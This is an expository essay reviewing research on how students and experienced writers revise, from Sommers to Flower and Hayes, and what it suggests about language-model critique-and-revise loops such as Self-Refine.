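# What research on human revision suggests about machine critique and revision

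## What revision is, and how a model is made to criticise and revise its own text

Revision is changing a text, or the plan for one, to try to improve it. For much of the twentieth century, American schools and colleges taught it as copy-editing, in which students corrected the spelling and grammar and handed the paper in. Researchers began to study seriously what writers do between drafts only in the 1970s, as Guislain recounts in *Revision* (1988), a survey of the field's early years. Many teachers now use "editing" for changes to spelling, grammar and word choice, and "revising" for changes that may add whole sections or start the piece again.

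Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also revise text. A developer can have a model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it using the comments, repeating the last two steps as often as seems worthwhile. Developers use these critique-and-revise loops to improve answers and to produce text for training later models. People who describe the loops often compare them to a person revising a draft, but the comparison is hard to check without agreed terms for what the person does.

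Jill Fitzgerald defined revision in a 1987 article, *Research on Revision in Writing*, and Haar quotes the definition in full in *Definitions and Distinctions*. Fitzgerald writes that revision "involves identifying discrepancies between intended and instantiated text", where the instantiated text is the words on the page. The writer then decides what could or should change and how, and makes the change. The change may be major or minor, may or may not affect the meaning, and may happen in the writer's head before anything is written down.

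This definition doesn't require the text to get better. A writer who notices a gap, misjudges it and spoils a good sentence has still revised. But the definition does require an intention, which makes the comparison with machines awkward. Someone who wrote "the law failed" and meant "the law failed in the cities" can compare the sentence with what they meant. A model revising a draft has the draft and the instructions in its prompt, and in practice those instructions have to stand in for the intended text.

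### Four kinds of change

Fitzgerald's definition covers both a moved comma and a new thesis. To tell such changes apart, most later researchers have used a scheme that Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published in 1981. *Analysing revisions in online writing* (Haugaard and Jensen, 2019) ranks it among the most influential models for analysing revision. The scheme's main division is between surface changes, which preserve the text's meaning, and meaning changes, which Faigley and Witte called text-base changes. An edit changes the meaning if it adds information that a reader could not have inferred from the old text, or removes information that a reader cannot infer from what remains.

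Each half then divides in two:

| | Kind of change | What it includes | Does a summary of the text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Formal | Spelling; tense, number and modality; abbreviation; punctuation; format | No |
| Surface | Meaning-preserving | Paraphrase, by any of six operations | No |
| Meaning | Microstructure | Information gained, lost or altered, by any of the six operations | No |
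| Meaning | Macrostructure | The same, on a scale that alters the gist | Yes |

The six operations are addition, deletion, substitution, permutation (reordering), distribution (spreading the material of one passage over several) and consolidation (combining several passages into one). All six occur in three of the four rows, so knowing that a writer deleted something is not enough to determine how deep the change was.

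The last column gives the test that separates microstructure from macrostructure, terms that Faigley and Witte took from psychology. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) described the meaning of a text at a local and a global level, with mental operations that reduce the local level to the global one. They called the global level the macrostructure and identified it with the gist. Kieras explains in *Abstracting Main Ideas from Technical Prose* that a reader who summarises a passage states its macrostructure in prose. So a researcher can check whether an edit changed the macrostructure by summarising the text before and after the edit and comparing the two summaries.

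Here is an invented paragraph to try this on, with a spelling mistake left in:

> The town library should open on Sundays. Saturday visits have doubled since 2019, and many familes can come only at the weekend. An extra shift would cost about £9,000 a year, which the council could take from its events budget.

A fair summary of the paragraph is that the library should open on Sundays because weekend demand has grown and the council can pay. Correcting "familes" is a formal change. Changing the start of the second sentence to "The library now gets twice as many Saturday visits as it did in 2019" is a meaning-preserving change, because a reader could infer either version from the other. Adding that most of those visits come after lunch is a microstructure change, because readers could not have inferred this but the summary still holds. Replacing the closing words with "which the council could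 find only by closing the library on Mondays" is a macrostructure change, because the paragraph now proposes trading one day for another and the old summary no longer fits.

The result of the test can depend on the length of the summary. A one-line summary of the library paragraph would leave out the £9,000 and a three-line summary might keep it, so the same correction to the figure could fall on either side. Researchers have also moved the line between surface and meaning to suit their material, so two studies that both cite Faigley and Witte's 1981 taxonomy may not have counted the same things. Daxenberger and Gurevych (2012), in *A Corpus-Based Study of Edit Categories in Featured and Non-Featured Wikipedia Articles*, based a scheme of 21 categories on that taxonomy, but counted every insertion or deletion of information in the text as a meaning change. Three people applied the scheme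 to 1,995 Wikipedia edits and reached an agreement of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. That is respectable for so many categories, but it shows that applying them still took judgement.

### How much changes, and how deep

The taxonomy makes it possible to separate two quantities that are easy to run together. One is the extent of editing, meaning how much of the wording changes. The other is depth, meaning how far the changes reach into what the text says. Here is the library paragraph again after heavy editing:

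> Our town's library should open on Sundays. Saturday attendance has doubled since 2019, and many families can't come on weekdays. Staffing the extra shift would cost about £9,000 a year, which the council's events budget could cover.

Software that compares the versions word by word would mark most of this as new, although the argument has not changed. Adding "not" after "should" in the original's opening sentence would reverse the claim. The reasons that follow would then count against the claim they are meant to support, so a careful writer would have to rework them too. Deep changes tend to require further changes in this way, while swapping in a synonym usually does not. In a real example from Daxenberger and Gurevych's collection, a Wikipedia editor made a short, deep edit by deleting "not" from "it is not a sacrament".

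How much a writer revises is a poor guide to the quality of the result. Guislain reports a 1980 study in which Lillian Bridwell had a hundred twelfth-grade students draft an essay in one class period and revise it in another. Ratings of the most heavily revised papers ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom, and one of the least revised papers was rated highly.

The depth of revision is a rather better guide to the quality of the second draft, on the evidence of *Annotation and Classification of Argumentative Writing Revisions* (2015). Zhang and Litman matched sentences between the first and second drafts of 47 high school students, who had written about Dante's *Inferno* and revised after exchanging comments with classmates. The students made 297 surface changes and 965 content changes. After allowing for first-draft scores, they found that students who made more content changes tended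 to have better second drafts (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation for surface changes was 0.14, which is not distinguishable from zero in a group this size. But 800 of the content changes were added sentences, and the average paper grew from 38 sentences to 53, so the figures cannot separate the benefit of revising more deeply from the benefit of writing more.

### The loop

The best-known critique-and-revise loop dates from 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, took the idea openly from human writing, and cited among others Linda Flower and John Hayes, who had built a model of composing from recordings of writers thinking aloud. Their everyday example is someone who types "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, sees that it sounds rude and writes a politer request. Self-Refine has a single model do all of this, with a different prompt for each job:

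```
draft[0] = model(drafting prompt, task)

for t = 0, 1, 2, 3:
    comments[t] = model(feedback prompt, task, draft[t])
    if comments[t] contains the stop signal:
        leave the loop
    draft[t+1] = model(revision prompt, task,
                       draft[0], comments[0], ..., draft[t], comments[t])

return the latest draft
```

The feedback prompt contains worked examples, each with a task, an output and comments on that output. Madaan and colleagues chose examples whose comments were specific (they pointed to particular phrases) and actionable (they proposed a remedy). For a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, such a comment points to the slow loop and recommends the formula n(n+1)/2. The examples in the revision prompt also include the improved output. When revising, the model also sees all the earlier drafts and comments, so that it is less likely to repeat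 a mistake. The process stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or when the comments include an agreed signal, such as a high enough score.

The revision step returns a complete new text. A human reviser can keep a sentence by leaving it alone, but the model has to generate every sentence again on each pass through the loop, and may change it each time.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the day, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The scores for GPT-4, the strongest of them, were these:

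| Task | What the score counts | One draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference, side by side | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference, side by side | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making up an acronym | Preference, side by side | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Variables with fitting names (%) | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved (%) | 27.3 | 36.0 |
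| Writing a sentence around 20 to 30 given words | Coverage of the words (%) | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Problems solved (%) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points across tasks and models, but this average does not mean much because it mixes percentages of problems solved with margins of preference between two replies. In dialogue, for example, the two figures add up to 100 because they are the shares of comparisons won by the original and the revised reply. The revised reply won about three times in four.

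In the maths row, GPT-3.5 gained nothing and the other two models gained 0.2 points each. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the comments. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was that everything looked good. Its first answers were wrong about a quarter of the time, so at least three in four of the wrong ones must have received that comment. The failure was in detection, the step where a reviser notices that something is wrong. When an outside source could tell the model that an answer was incorrect, the gains rose above five points.

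When the model could find something to criticise, the quality of its comments mattered, though more in some tasks than in others. ChatGPT alone sped up 23.9 per cent of the programs. This rose to 24.8 per cent with repeated rewriting but no comments, 26.0 with generic comments such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5 with specific ones. The difference was much larger in sentiment reversal, where the score was 43.2 with specific comments and 31.2 with generic ones. Most of the benefit came early. Averaged over the three models, the code score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two. With acronyms, a later round sometimes improved one quality and damaged another, so the loop had to score each version on several qualities and choose among them.

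These tasks provide little evidence about depth of revision in Faigley and Witte's sense. Improving variable names doesn't change what a program does, so it is about the closest thing in code to a paraphrase. Reversing a review does change its meaning, but the task requires that change. A word missing from a list of thirty is easy to detect with the list at hand. None of the seven tasks gave a model a long argument with a structural fault.

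Self-Refine is still used, although the models of 2023 are long out of date. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the standard ways to get better answers from a model without further training, and repeats the comparison with a person revising a draft. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a newer technique. The baseline runs for up to ten rounds with generic feedback prompts, on the grounds that task-specific prompts can inflate the results. This precaution reflects doubts about self-refinement that other researchers raised soon after 2023.

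### Where the comments come from, and who scores the result

In Self-Refine, the model that wrote the draft also comments on it, then revises it without any outside information about what is wrong. This is called self-refinement. Part of its appeal was that it didn't need a specially trained reviser or a large set of human judgements, as earlier methods had. The same loop can use comments from a second model, a teacher, a classmate or the user. Comments can also come from a test, as when a developer runs the program and passes on the error message, or from checking the draft's claims against the document they came from. If the comments tell the model which faults to correct, the procedure is called guided refinement. Loops that make training data can use any of these kinds of comments. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model criticises drafts against a list of written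 principles.

The maths result suggests why the source of the comments matters so much. A failed test provides new information about the draft, while a model's comments from rereading its own solution may provide none, even if they are fluent.

Revision studies also need a way to decide whether the revised text is better. Machine studies often use a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human reader. Madaan and colleagues ran blind comparisons with human readers for some of the outputs and used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preference. They reported a match between the two of 82 per cent for sentiment reversal, 71 for dialogue and 68 for acronyms, and called this high. If those are rates of agreement, GPT-4 and the human readers disagreed on nearly one acronym in three. When GPT-4 also judges its own revisions, the same model has written the draft,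 found the faults, made the repairs and scored the result. If it favours smooth wording, it would give higher scores to revisions that only smooth the wording, and readers could not tell this from the scores.

That worry has a human precedent. Faigley and Witte found that inexperienced writers made mostly surface changes, and a student who thinks of revision as tidying will probably be pleased with a tidier draft. We need evidence to tell whether critique-and-revise loops have this weakness, and which other failings of human revisers they share. The first step is to look at what people do when they revise.

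## How students and experienced writers revise, and what eight minutes of instruction changed

Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, compared twenty college freshmen with twenty adults who had much more writing practice. The freshmen were in their first term of composition classes at Boston University and the University of Oklahoma. The adults, from Boston and Oklahoma City, included journalists, editors and academics. Each participant wrote three essays (one expressive, one explanatory, one persuasive) and rewrote each twice, producing 360 drafts in all.

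Sommers coded each change by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme, her name for the extended statement of one idea). She also interviewed the writers after each essay and used the transcripts to rank what each of them cared about when revising. Her coding captures the size of a change but not whether it altered the meaning, so a substituted sentence could be a paraphrase or a new claim. A year later, Faigley and Witte built their taxonomy on whether a change altered the meaning.

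She describes how the changes were distributed but gives no counts. The students mostly deleted or replaced words and phrases, and rarely added or reordered anything. The adults used all four operations at every level. Their changes were concentrated at the sentence level, and most were additions and deletions.

Most of the students didn't use the word "revision", which they regarded as their teachers' word. They talked about scratching out, marking out or reviewing. One described fetching a thesaurus when a word looked bland or trite. Sommers called this a "thesaurus philosophy of writing", in which the essay's meaning is already settled and only needs better words. The students worried about repeating words and would replace one that came up too often, but they would still make the same point twice in different language. They reworked their ideas only in the introduction, where they tried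 out two or three opening paragraphs. Sommers thought this early attention to the thesis did harm because it committed students to a position before they had found out what they wanted to say.

### When the students stopped

Whenever Sommers asked students why they hadn't changed more, they gave much the same answer. They "knew something larger was wrong" but rightly doubted that moving words around would help. Sommers thought they had methods for revising words and sentences but none for the whole essay, so they couldn't identify the larger problem, reorder the argument or ask what their readers needed.

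These answers don't establish that the students sensed trouble while they were revising. They mentioned it only when an interviewer asked why they had stopped, and by then it was easy to agree that something was wrong. Elsewhere in the article, Sommers writes that students "do not see the incongruities" between what they intended and what they wrote. That is compatible with their answers if they had a vague sense of trouble but couldn't locate it.

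The students stopped revising when they decided that they had broken none of the rules they had learned, such as never beginning a sentence with a conjunction or ending one with a preposition. Rules like these are easy to check, but an essay can follow all of them and still have an argument that fails. The invented paragraph about the town library would have passed as soon as someone corrected "familes", whether or not the council could afford the extra shift. A critique-and-revise loop also needs a stopping rule. If its critiques cover only faults of this kind, it will stop once those are fixed, even if the argument still fails.

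### What the adults attended to, and in what order

The experienced writers were mainly concerned with the form of the argument. They described looking for a framework, a pattern or a design. Their first drafts tended to be scattered attempts to define a subject. In the second draft, they looked for how the parts were related and decided what to leave out.

The adults' next concern was the reader. One of them, writing about the energy crisis, replaced public examples with private ones, reasoning that they would be less controversial and so more persuasive. Carol Berkenkotter saw something similar in 1983 when she studied how Donald Murray, a leading advocate of constant rewriting, worked on his own writing. Murray's theory was that writers first revise for themselves, to discover what they have to say, and then revise again for other people. But Guislain reports that Murray made his most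 substantial changes as he began thinking about his audience.

The experienced writers paid more attention to vocabulary and style in later drafts. One of them, borrowing an image from New York's 1977 blackout, said she shut off her editing in the first two drafts and some of her ideas in the third so that she would finish. Sommers warns against treating this as a fixed sequence, because the writers had all the same concerns in every draft, but in different proportions.

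In a later study, *Professional Writers and Revision*, Horning watched a university writing teacher think aloud as she spent an hour on a page-and-a-half draft. The teacher read the whole draft before changing anything. She then marked an out-of-order paragraph to move to the end for the time being and expanded another into two.

The adults still had no clear point at which to stop revising. One told Sommers that it felt possible to keep rewriting forever, and liked the idea that a piece of writing is "never finished, just abandoned".

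The adults were older than the students and many of them worked with text for a living, so the study can't isolate the effect of practice in revising. As Guislain points out, Sommers also had nobody rate the essays. She assumed that the adults' revisions produced better essays, which is likely, but her data can't show that their way of revising was the reason. All forty writers also suggested revisions to the same anonymous composition. That would have been the fairest comparison, because everyone started from the same text, but the article doesn't report those results separately.

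### More revision and better revision

Murray held that "writing is rewriting", and several studies in the 1970s assumed that better writers revise more. In 1974 Charles Stallard compared fifteen good student writers with fifteen picked at random, and the good writers made more revisions and more substantial ones. Richard Beach sorted 26 older undergraduates by how much they revised and found that the heavy revisers were better at distancing themselves from their drafts and considering them as a whole. But Beach had no ratings of quality, so he couldn't tell whether the heavy revisers' final papers were better.

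Barbara Hansen called rewriting a waste of time. Over a semester, 49 of her students either corrected their compositions or rewrote them, and the two groups' writing improved by similar amounts. Guislain objects that Hansen used class discussion to teach revision skills to the group that was supposed to learn only proofreading, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

In Lillian Bridwell's 1980 study, twelfth-grade students described a place, and independent raters scored both their first and revised drafts. Surface and word-level changes made up 57 per cent of all changes. The second drafts were longer and better than the first, but the most heavily revised papers received scores across the whole range.

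These two results are compatible. Revising helped the average paper, but the amount of revising did little to predict a particular paper's final score. This may be partly because a weak first draft gives its writer more to change. A student who revises heavily and finishes in the middle of the scale may have started near the bottom, while one who changes three words may have started with a good draft. Final scores alone can't show whether heavy revision improved a weak draft or did no good.

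In *Revisions by EFL College Writers in Japan*, Kobayashi studied eighteen students at Hiroshima University who wrote an essay in English in April 1990 and revised it at the end of a thirteen-week writing course. Their average score rose from 47 to 67 per cent, but the number of revisions a student made was almost unrelated to how much the student's score improved (the correlation was −0.12). One student made 37 revisions and gained 6 per cent, while another made 27 and gained 43.

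With so few students, the true correlation could be between about −0.56 and 0.37, so Kobayashi's result rules out only a strong benefit from revising more. The course also taught organisation, so the gains can't all have come from revising. Still, Kobayashi's and Bridwell's results agree in direction, even though the studies used different students and measures.

Faigley and Witte's 1981 results make it even harder to treat the number of changes as a sign of skill. They compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts, supposedly the better writers, made fewer changes than the advanced students. One explanation, which Witte developed later, is that writers can revise a plan or a sentence in their heads before writing it down. If they have already settled the structure that way, the page will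 show few corrections.

Faigley and Witte also had the experts revise the inexperienced students' essays. The experts made more macrostructure changes, which would alter a summary of the essay, than inexperienced writers did. How much and how deeply experts revise therefore seems to depend on the text as well as on their skill. Faigley and Witte thought revision was probably also affected by factors such as the reason for writing, the genre, the length of the task, and the writer's familiarity with the subject and audience. They suggested that writing skill consists partly in responding to these factors. Each group had only six writers, so one unusual writer could noticeably shift its results, which is a reason to trust the general pattern more than the exact ranking.

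### Deeper revisers, or deeper faults?

If the text matters this much, the best-known finding in this research, that experts make deeper changes than students, has a second explanation. When people revise their own drafts, the researcher doesn't control what is wrong with the drafts. Experts may make deep changes because most faults in their drafts are deep, while students may have so many spelling and grammar mistakes to fix that they never get to the argument.

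Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997), in *La révision de texte*, raised this objection and designed a study to address it. They gave the same stories to 35 students in the last year of secondary school in Quebec and to eight teachers of French. Each story was 740 to 800 words long, and the researchers had planted a known number of problems in it. Three stories each contained one kind of problem, and a fourth mixed the kinds as a check. The revisers had up to 70 minutes for each story and didn't know how the problems were arranged.

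| Kind of problem | Example | Number planted | Fixed by students (%) | Fixed by teachers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A spelling or punctuation mistake | 45 | 31.5 | 81.2 |
| Confused wording | A pronoun that could refer to more than one person | 15 | 34.7 | 67.6 |
| Microstructure | A bicycle that is red at the start and blue at the end | 8 | 25.0 | 46.9 |

The teachers fixed more problems of every kind, and their lead was largest on surface problems, where students are thought to concentrate. Vigneau and colleagues therefore rejected their hypothesis, based on Sommers, Bridwell, and Faigley and Witte, that depth would be the main difference between the groups. In their view, experienced revisers are better at matching the correction to the problem. When the teachers corrected a surface problem, they used a surface change 97 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for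 the students. The students' success rate also fell more as problems got harder, from 44 per cent for the easy ones to 24 per cent for the hardest, while the teachers' rate fell from 85 to 75 per cent.

This is good evidence that students' surface editing is often poor. A student can spend all the available time on spelling and still miss two-thirds of the mistakes. An important limitation of this test of Sommers's claim is that Vigneau and colleagues planted no macrostructure problems, because they found that level hard to distinguish from the one above it in the table. The stories therefore had no equivalent of an essay whose argument is in the wrong order or doesn't support its conclusion, the faults Sommers's students said they couldn't handle. Correcting French is also part of a French teacher's job, which would widen the gap on spelling and grammar in particular.

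In other studies, students made many changes to meaning. In Kobayashi's class, about 70 per cent of the less experienced writers' revisions added, removed or altered information. The high school students in Zhang and Litman's study, who had comments from classmates, made more than three times as many content changes as surface changes. In both cases, someone had drawn the students' attention to more than correctness. The coding schemes differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Bridwell's.

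Kobayashi also found the opposite of the usual pattern between groups. Revisions that spanned several sentences or more made up 16 per cent of the less experienced writers' changes and only 6 per cent of the more experienced writers'. The experienced group had just three people, so the difference may mean nothing. Kobayashi's explanation is that a writer who can't repair a passage may keep its gist and reword it completely. An expert who judges a passage beyond repair may do the same. A large change can therefore be a way around a fault that the writer never identified. Similarly, a model in a revision loop returns a whole new text each time and can change a great deal without having located anything wrong.

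### Lacking the skill, or misunderstanding the task

Teachers still see students who only tidy their drafts, and *Teaching Revision*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison guide for instructors, offers two explanations. Students may mean something different by "revision" from what their teachers mean. Those who do understand, and are willing, may still make only superficial corrections because they lack strategies for more fundamental changes.

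The first explanation is what John Hayes, Linda Flower and colleagues called task definition, the starting point of the model of revision they published in 1987. Task definition is the writer's usually unspoken idea of what revising involves, and it determines which problems the writer looks for and how the writer deals with them. A student who thinks revising means correcting sentences will read the draft for faulty sentences, and might never try to reorganise the essay despite being quite capable of it.

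American students of the period had good reason to define revision narrowly. Guislain cites Wall and Petrosky's survey of 248 freshmen in the autumn of 1979, in which seventy per cent reported that their teachers had seldom or never required revision beyond correcting errors. They had also seldom or never shown a teacher a working draft for advice. The students may have forgotten lessons that made no impression on them, but their recollections agree with Sommers's view that students "do what they have been taught to do".

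Students may also revise less because they are less motivated. Sharon Pianko watched seventeen college students compose, and none of them attempted a major revision. Pianko attributed this to a lack of commitment to school writing, which the students wanted to finish quickly. Sommers disagreed, and thought her students were willing to revise but knew only one narrow way to do it. Almost all of these studies are limited because the students wrote on topics someone else had chosen, often for no reader except a teacher or researcher. A freshman with an assigned essay may not have the same reason to revise as an editor who rewrites an article five times.

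Horning argues that teachers focus too much on skills and too little on what she calls awareness. In earlier case studies of nine professionals, including lawyers, academics and clergy, she found writers who knew their own habits and could change their approach when a draft was going badly. One, a strong introvert who normally worked alone, asked others for help when she had difficulty. The case studies included no students, so they don't show that awareness is what students lack.

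Surveys and observations can't really separate these explanations, because a student whose teachers never asked for restructuring will have both a narrow idea of revision and no practice at anything broader. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change the student's idea of the task without giving the student time to learn a new skill.

### The eight-minute experiment

John Hayes, who helped develop the 1987 model, and David Wallace set out to do roughly this. Their 1991 paper, *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, reports an experiment in which two groups of freshmen revised the same text, which the researchers supplied. One group first received eight minutes of instruction in global revision, meaning revision aimed at the purpose, argument, structure or audience of the whole text. The researchers asked the other group only to make the text better. The data came from 38 students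 altogether.

Judges rated the instructed group's revised texts significantly higher in quality than the other group's and found significantly more global revision in them. The benefit also appeared to be spread across the instructed group, rather than limited to a few students who already knew how to restructure a text while everyone else carried on correcting sentences.

Eight minutes is very little time to learn to reorganise an argument. Students who did it better afterwards must already have had much of the necessary ability, without realising that revising called for it. The improvement in their texts supports this reading. If they had only made more global changes, they might just have been doing what the researchers seemed to want. Because their texts also improved, at least some of the larger changes were probably good.

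The size of the effect is harder to judge. The 38 students were split into two groups of about 19, and groups that small have to differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation to pass an ordinary significance test. A difference that large would put the average instructed student ahead of roughly three-quarters of the others. That would be a remarkable gain from eight minutes of instruction, but small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, so the true benefit may well be smaller.

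Alternatively, the instruction may have taught the students a method. Wallace and Hayes contrasted experts, who "read through the entire text to identify major problems" before working on the whole, with novices, who began changing things at once and searched for local errors. RayS (2011), who quotes the passage on the teaching blog *Research*, asks what would happen if teachers simply told students to read the whole draft before changing it. Reading to the end first is a strategy that a teacher can explain in a sentence. The two explanations therefore differ less than they first appear to, because Sommers's students may have lacked strategies for handling a whole essay, as she believed, and some of those strategies may be very quick to teach.

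All the students revised the same supplied draft, so differences between first drafts can't explain the result, though they might in Bridwell's study. But the draft was someone else's work, so the students had no attachment to its sentences and no knowledge of what its author had meant beyond what was on the page. The result also depends on the draft the researchers chose, because instruction in global revision can help most when a text has large faults. If the draft had been well organised but full of spelling mistakes, students with the same instructions might have rearranged what was already sound and neglected the spelling.

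### Trying it on students' own drafts

Five years later, Wallace and Hayes returned to the question with four other researchers. *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?* (1996) reported their two experiments with students in college writing courses. This time the students revised drafts of their own college application letters, and the researchers prompted some of them to revise globally.

In the first experiment, students who received the prompt improved their drafts more than those who didn't. This extends the 1991 result to students' own texts and removes the concern that global revision is easier on someone else's writing. Unlike many classroom essays, an application letter has a recognisable reader and purpose. That makes the task more realistic but may have made the prompt easier to follow, since students can readily imagine what an admissions officer wants to know.

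The second experiment gave the same writing task to students with low scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The prompt did not improve these students' revisions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that prompting may help students at the usual entry level for college writing but does not help those at a more basic level.

Together with the earlier experiment, this suggests that each explanation is partly right, and that a new definition of the task helps people who already have the skill to act on it but does little for people who don't. Sommers's freshmen had verbal scores between 450 and 600, so a prompt could probably have helped many of them. Still, a significant result in one experiment and none in another doesn't prove that the two groups respond differently. The clearest evidence would be a single experiment that included both kinds of student and directly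 tested whether the prompt helped one more than the other.

The comparison with machines is unusually close here because the prompt is the only definition of the task that a model receives. A developer who asks a model to "improve this draft" gives it much the same instruction as the students in the 1991 comparison group received. The human results suggest that an instruction to revise globally is worth trying on a model that can already find and repair large faults, but that it won't supply that ability to a model that lacks it.

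The instruction could have failed with the weaker students for more than one reason. Some may have reread their letters for large problems, as the prompt asked, and found none. Others may have seen that a letter was badly organised but moved its paragraphs around without improving it. A teacher would need to know which happened, because the first group needs help reading the draft and the second needs help repairing it.

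## How writers notice, name and fix problems in a text

*Detection, Diagnosis, and the Strategies of Revision*, a 1986 article by Flower, Hayes and three colleagues, distinguishes detection, which is noticing that a text has a problem, from diagnosis, which is saying what kind of problem it is. A diagnosis lets the writer choose a suitable fix. A student who rereads a badly organised letter and finds nothing wrong has failed at detection. A reader who thinks "this sounds off" about a sentence has detected a problem, and one who thinks "this pronoun could refer to two people" has also diagnosed it.

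Guislain explains that in the group's 1987 model, a writer's idea of a problem can range from vague to well defined, and it becomes a diagnosis when the writer can place the problem in a familiar category. The writer can then ignore the problem, put it off, look for more information, rewrite the passage, or use the diagnosis to revise it. Experts sometimes had good reasons to ignore a problem, while inexperienced writers often ignored problems by default.

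Different faults require different kinds of reading to detect. Recognising words is enough to catch "familes" in the paragraph about the town library. A reader has to work out the gist of a text to notice that it is incoherent, and has to imagine somebody else reading it to notice that the tone is wrong. Hayes, Flower and colleagues found that novices were less likely than experts to infer the gist or the writer's intentions, or to consider what readers needed. Novices would therefore never have noticed many large faults.

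### The coach's letter

In the 1986 study, Flower and colleagues gave students, teachers and professional writers a coach's letter to a colleague about taking part in college sports, and asked them to turn it into a handout for freshmen. The letter contained planted problems. Becker, in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, reports that the expert writers detected only 58 per cent of these problems, yet 91 per cent were gone from their finished versions.

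The experts removed at least 33 of every 100 planted problems without noticing them, which is nearly four in five of the problems they failed to detect. This minimum assumes that they removed every problem they did detect.

Flower and colleagues explained the gap with two rules. Under the rule of precedence, a writer who finds a global problem gives it priority and stops searching for others. For example, someone who sees that a letter addresses the wrong reader has little reason to check the commas in paragraphs they will have to replace. Under the rule of density, a writer who keeps finding problems decides that rewriting everything is more efficient than fixing the faults one at a time. In both cases, the experts stopped listing faults early, and their new text no longer contained many of the old ones.

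The experts' 58 per cent therefore partly reflects their decisions about what was worth looking for, and probably understates how well they could have read the letter. The students had more trouble detecting the planted problems and added many new ones as they rewrote. Becker gives no comparable percentages for the students, so it is unclear how far behind the experts they were.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Guislain points out that the think-aloud recordings Flower and Hayes used capture only part of what a writer thinks. An expert who silently noticed a clumsy phrase and dropped it could have been counted as missing it. The task also encouraged rewriting, because a letter to a colleague needs a lot of work to become a handout for freshmen. The gap might have been much smaller with a text that already suited its readers. A planted problem also disappears if the writer deletes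 the passage around it, even if that passage contained something useful.

Still, the gap makes it risky to infer from the finished text which problems the writer noticed. Likewise, in a critique-and-revise loop, if most of the first draft's faults are gone from the second, we can't tell from the drafts alone how many the model had identified.

### Two routes from a problem to a new text

Flower and colleagues described two main routes to a repair. A writer can detect a problem and rewrite the passage, or diagnose the problem and revise what is there. To see how they differ, suppose that the library paragraph had ended with this sentence:

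> An extra shift would have an anual cost of about £9,000, which it could take from its events budget.

The money is the council's, but a reader could easily take "it" to mean the library. A writer who only senses that the sentence is bad may keep its gist and start again:

> Opening on Sundays would cost the library about £9,000 a year, which could come from its events budget.

The new sentence doesn't use the word "annual", so the misspelling is gone, though the writer may never have seen it. But the writer has guessed wrongly about the money, and the sentence now clearly assigns the budget to the library. A writer who diagnoses an unclear pronoun will change "it" to "the council". That small edit repairs the meaning but leaves "anual" misspelled, because the writer was attending to the pronoun.

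Becker explains the demands that rewriting and revising each place on memory. On a complex task, rewriting can overload working memory, the limited mental store that holds whatever a person is currently using, because the writer has to plan and word new text at the same time. Novices tend to choose it because it looks easier. Revising requires less new text but more knowledge, since the writer has to recognise the problem, categorise it and recall a suitable remedy. Flower and colleagues compared this to chess, where masters "planned no further ahead than normal players" but planned better moves. Experienced writers similarly see many textual problems as familiar patterns.

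Revising works best when a passage is mostly sound and has a few faults that the writer can name. Rewriting makes more sense when there are many faults, when one fault affects everything (as when a text addresses the wrong reader), or when the writer can't work out what is wrong. To rewrite, a writer must know what the passage is supposed to do and be able to compose a better one. Becker thinks the students had difficulty knowing what their passages were supposed to do, because they struggled to decide which intentions to plan around.

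Rewriting probably also fixes faults of wording more reliably than faults of content. A misspelling or tangled clause usually disappears when the writer replaces the old wording, but a false claim or missing reason is part of the gist, which the writer carries over into the new version. Someone who rewrites without first diagnosing the problem can therefore fix dozens of small faults and still reproduce the large one. This is a particular concern with loops like Self-Refine, where every revision is a rewrite.

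### Compare, diagnose, operate

A few years before the study of the coach's letter, Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter tried to find out where children's revision breaks down. They divided revision into three steps: comparing the text with what it was meant to say, diagnosing any mismatch, and operating on the text by choosing a tactic and making the change. A writer can also resolve a mismatch by keeping the text and changing the intention.

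Scardamalia and Bereiter suspected that children could do each step but could not manage them all while composing. They therefore gave children a simple routine designed to take up less attention. According to Guislain, ninety pupils in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades (roughly ages nine to fourteen) took part. After writing each sentence, a child chose one of eleven ready-made evaluations and explained the choice to a researcher. The child then picked one of six tactics, attempted the revision and went on to the next sentence.

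The children mostly chose appropriate evaluations, but on average only the eighth-graders gave appropriate reasons for them. Older children were also better at choosing an effective tactic. So the younger children could often tell what kind of effect a sentence had on a reader, but couldn't say what in the sentence caused it.

Becker reports that 74 per cent of the children thought the procedure made writing easier, but that their revisions usually did not improve the text. This suggests that asking users is an unreliable way to judge a revision method. Cards telling the children what to consider next may well have made writing easier without enabling them to do anything useful with their answers.

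The design may have contributed to the disappointing results. The children worked one sentence at a time, so they had little opportunity to notice that two paragraphs were in the wrong order or that the ending contradicted the beginning. Scardamalia and Bereiter also warned that the difficulty might come from a lack of practice rather than ability. They thought a person could become a fluent and productive writer without ever getting very good at diagnosing problems.

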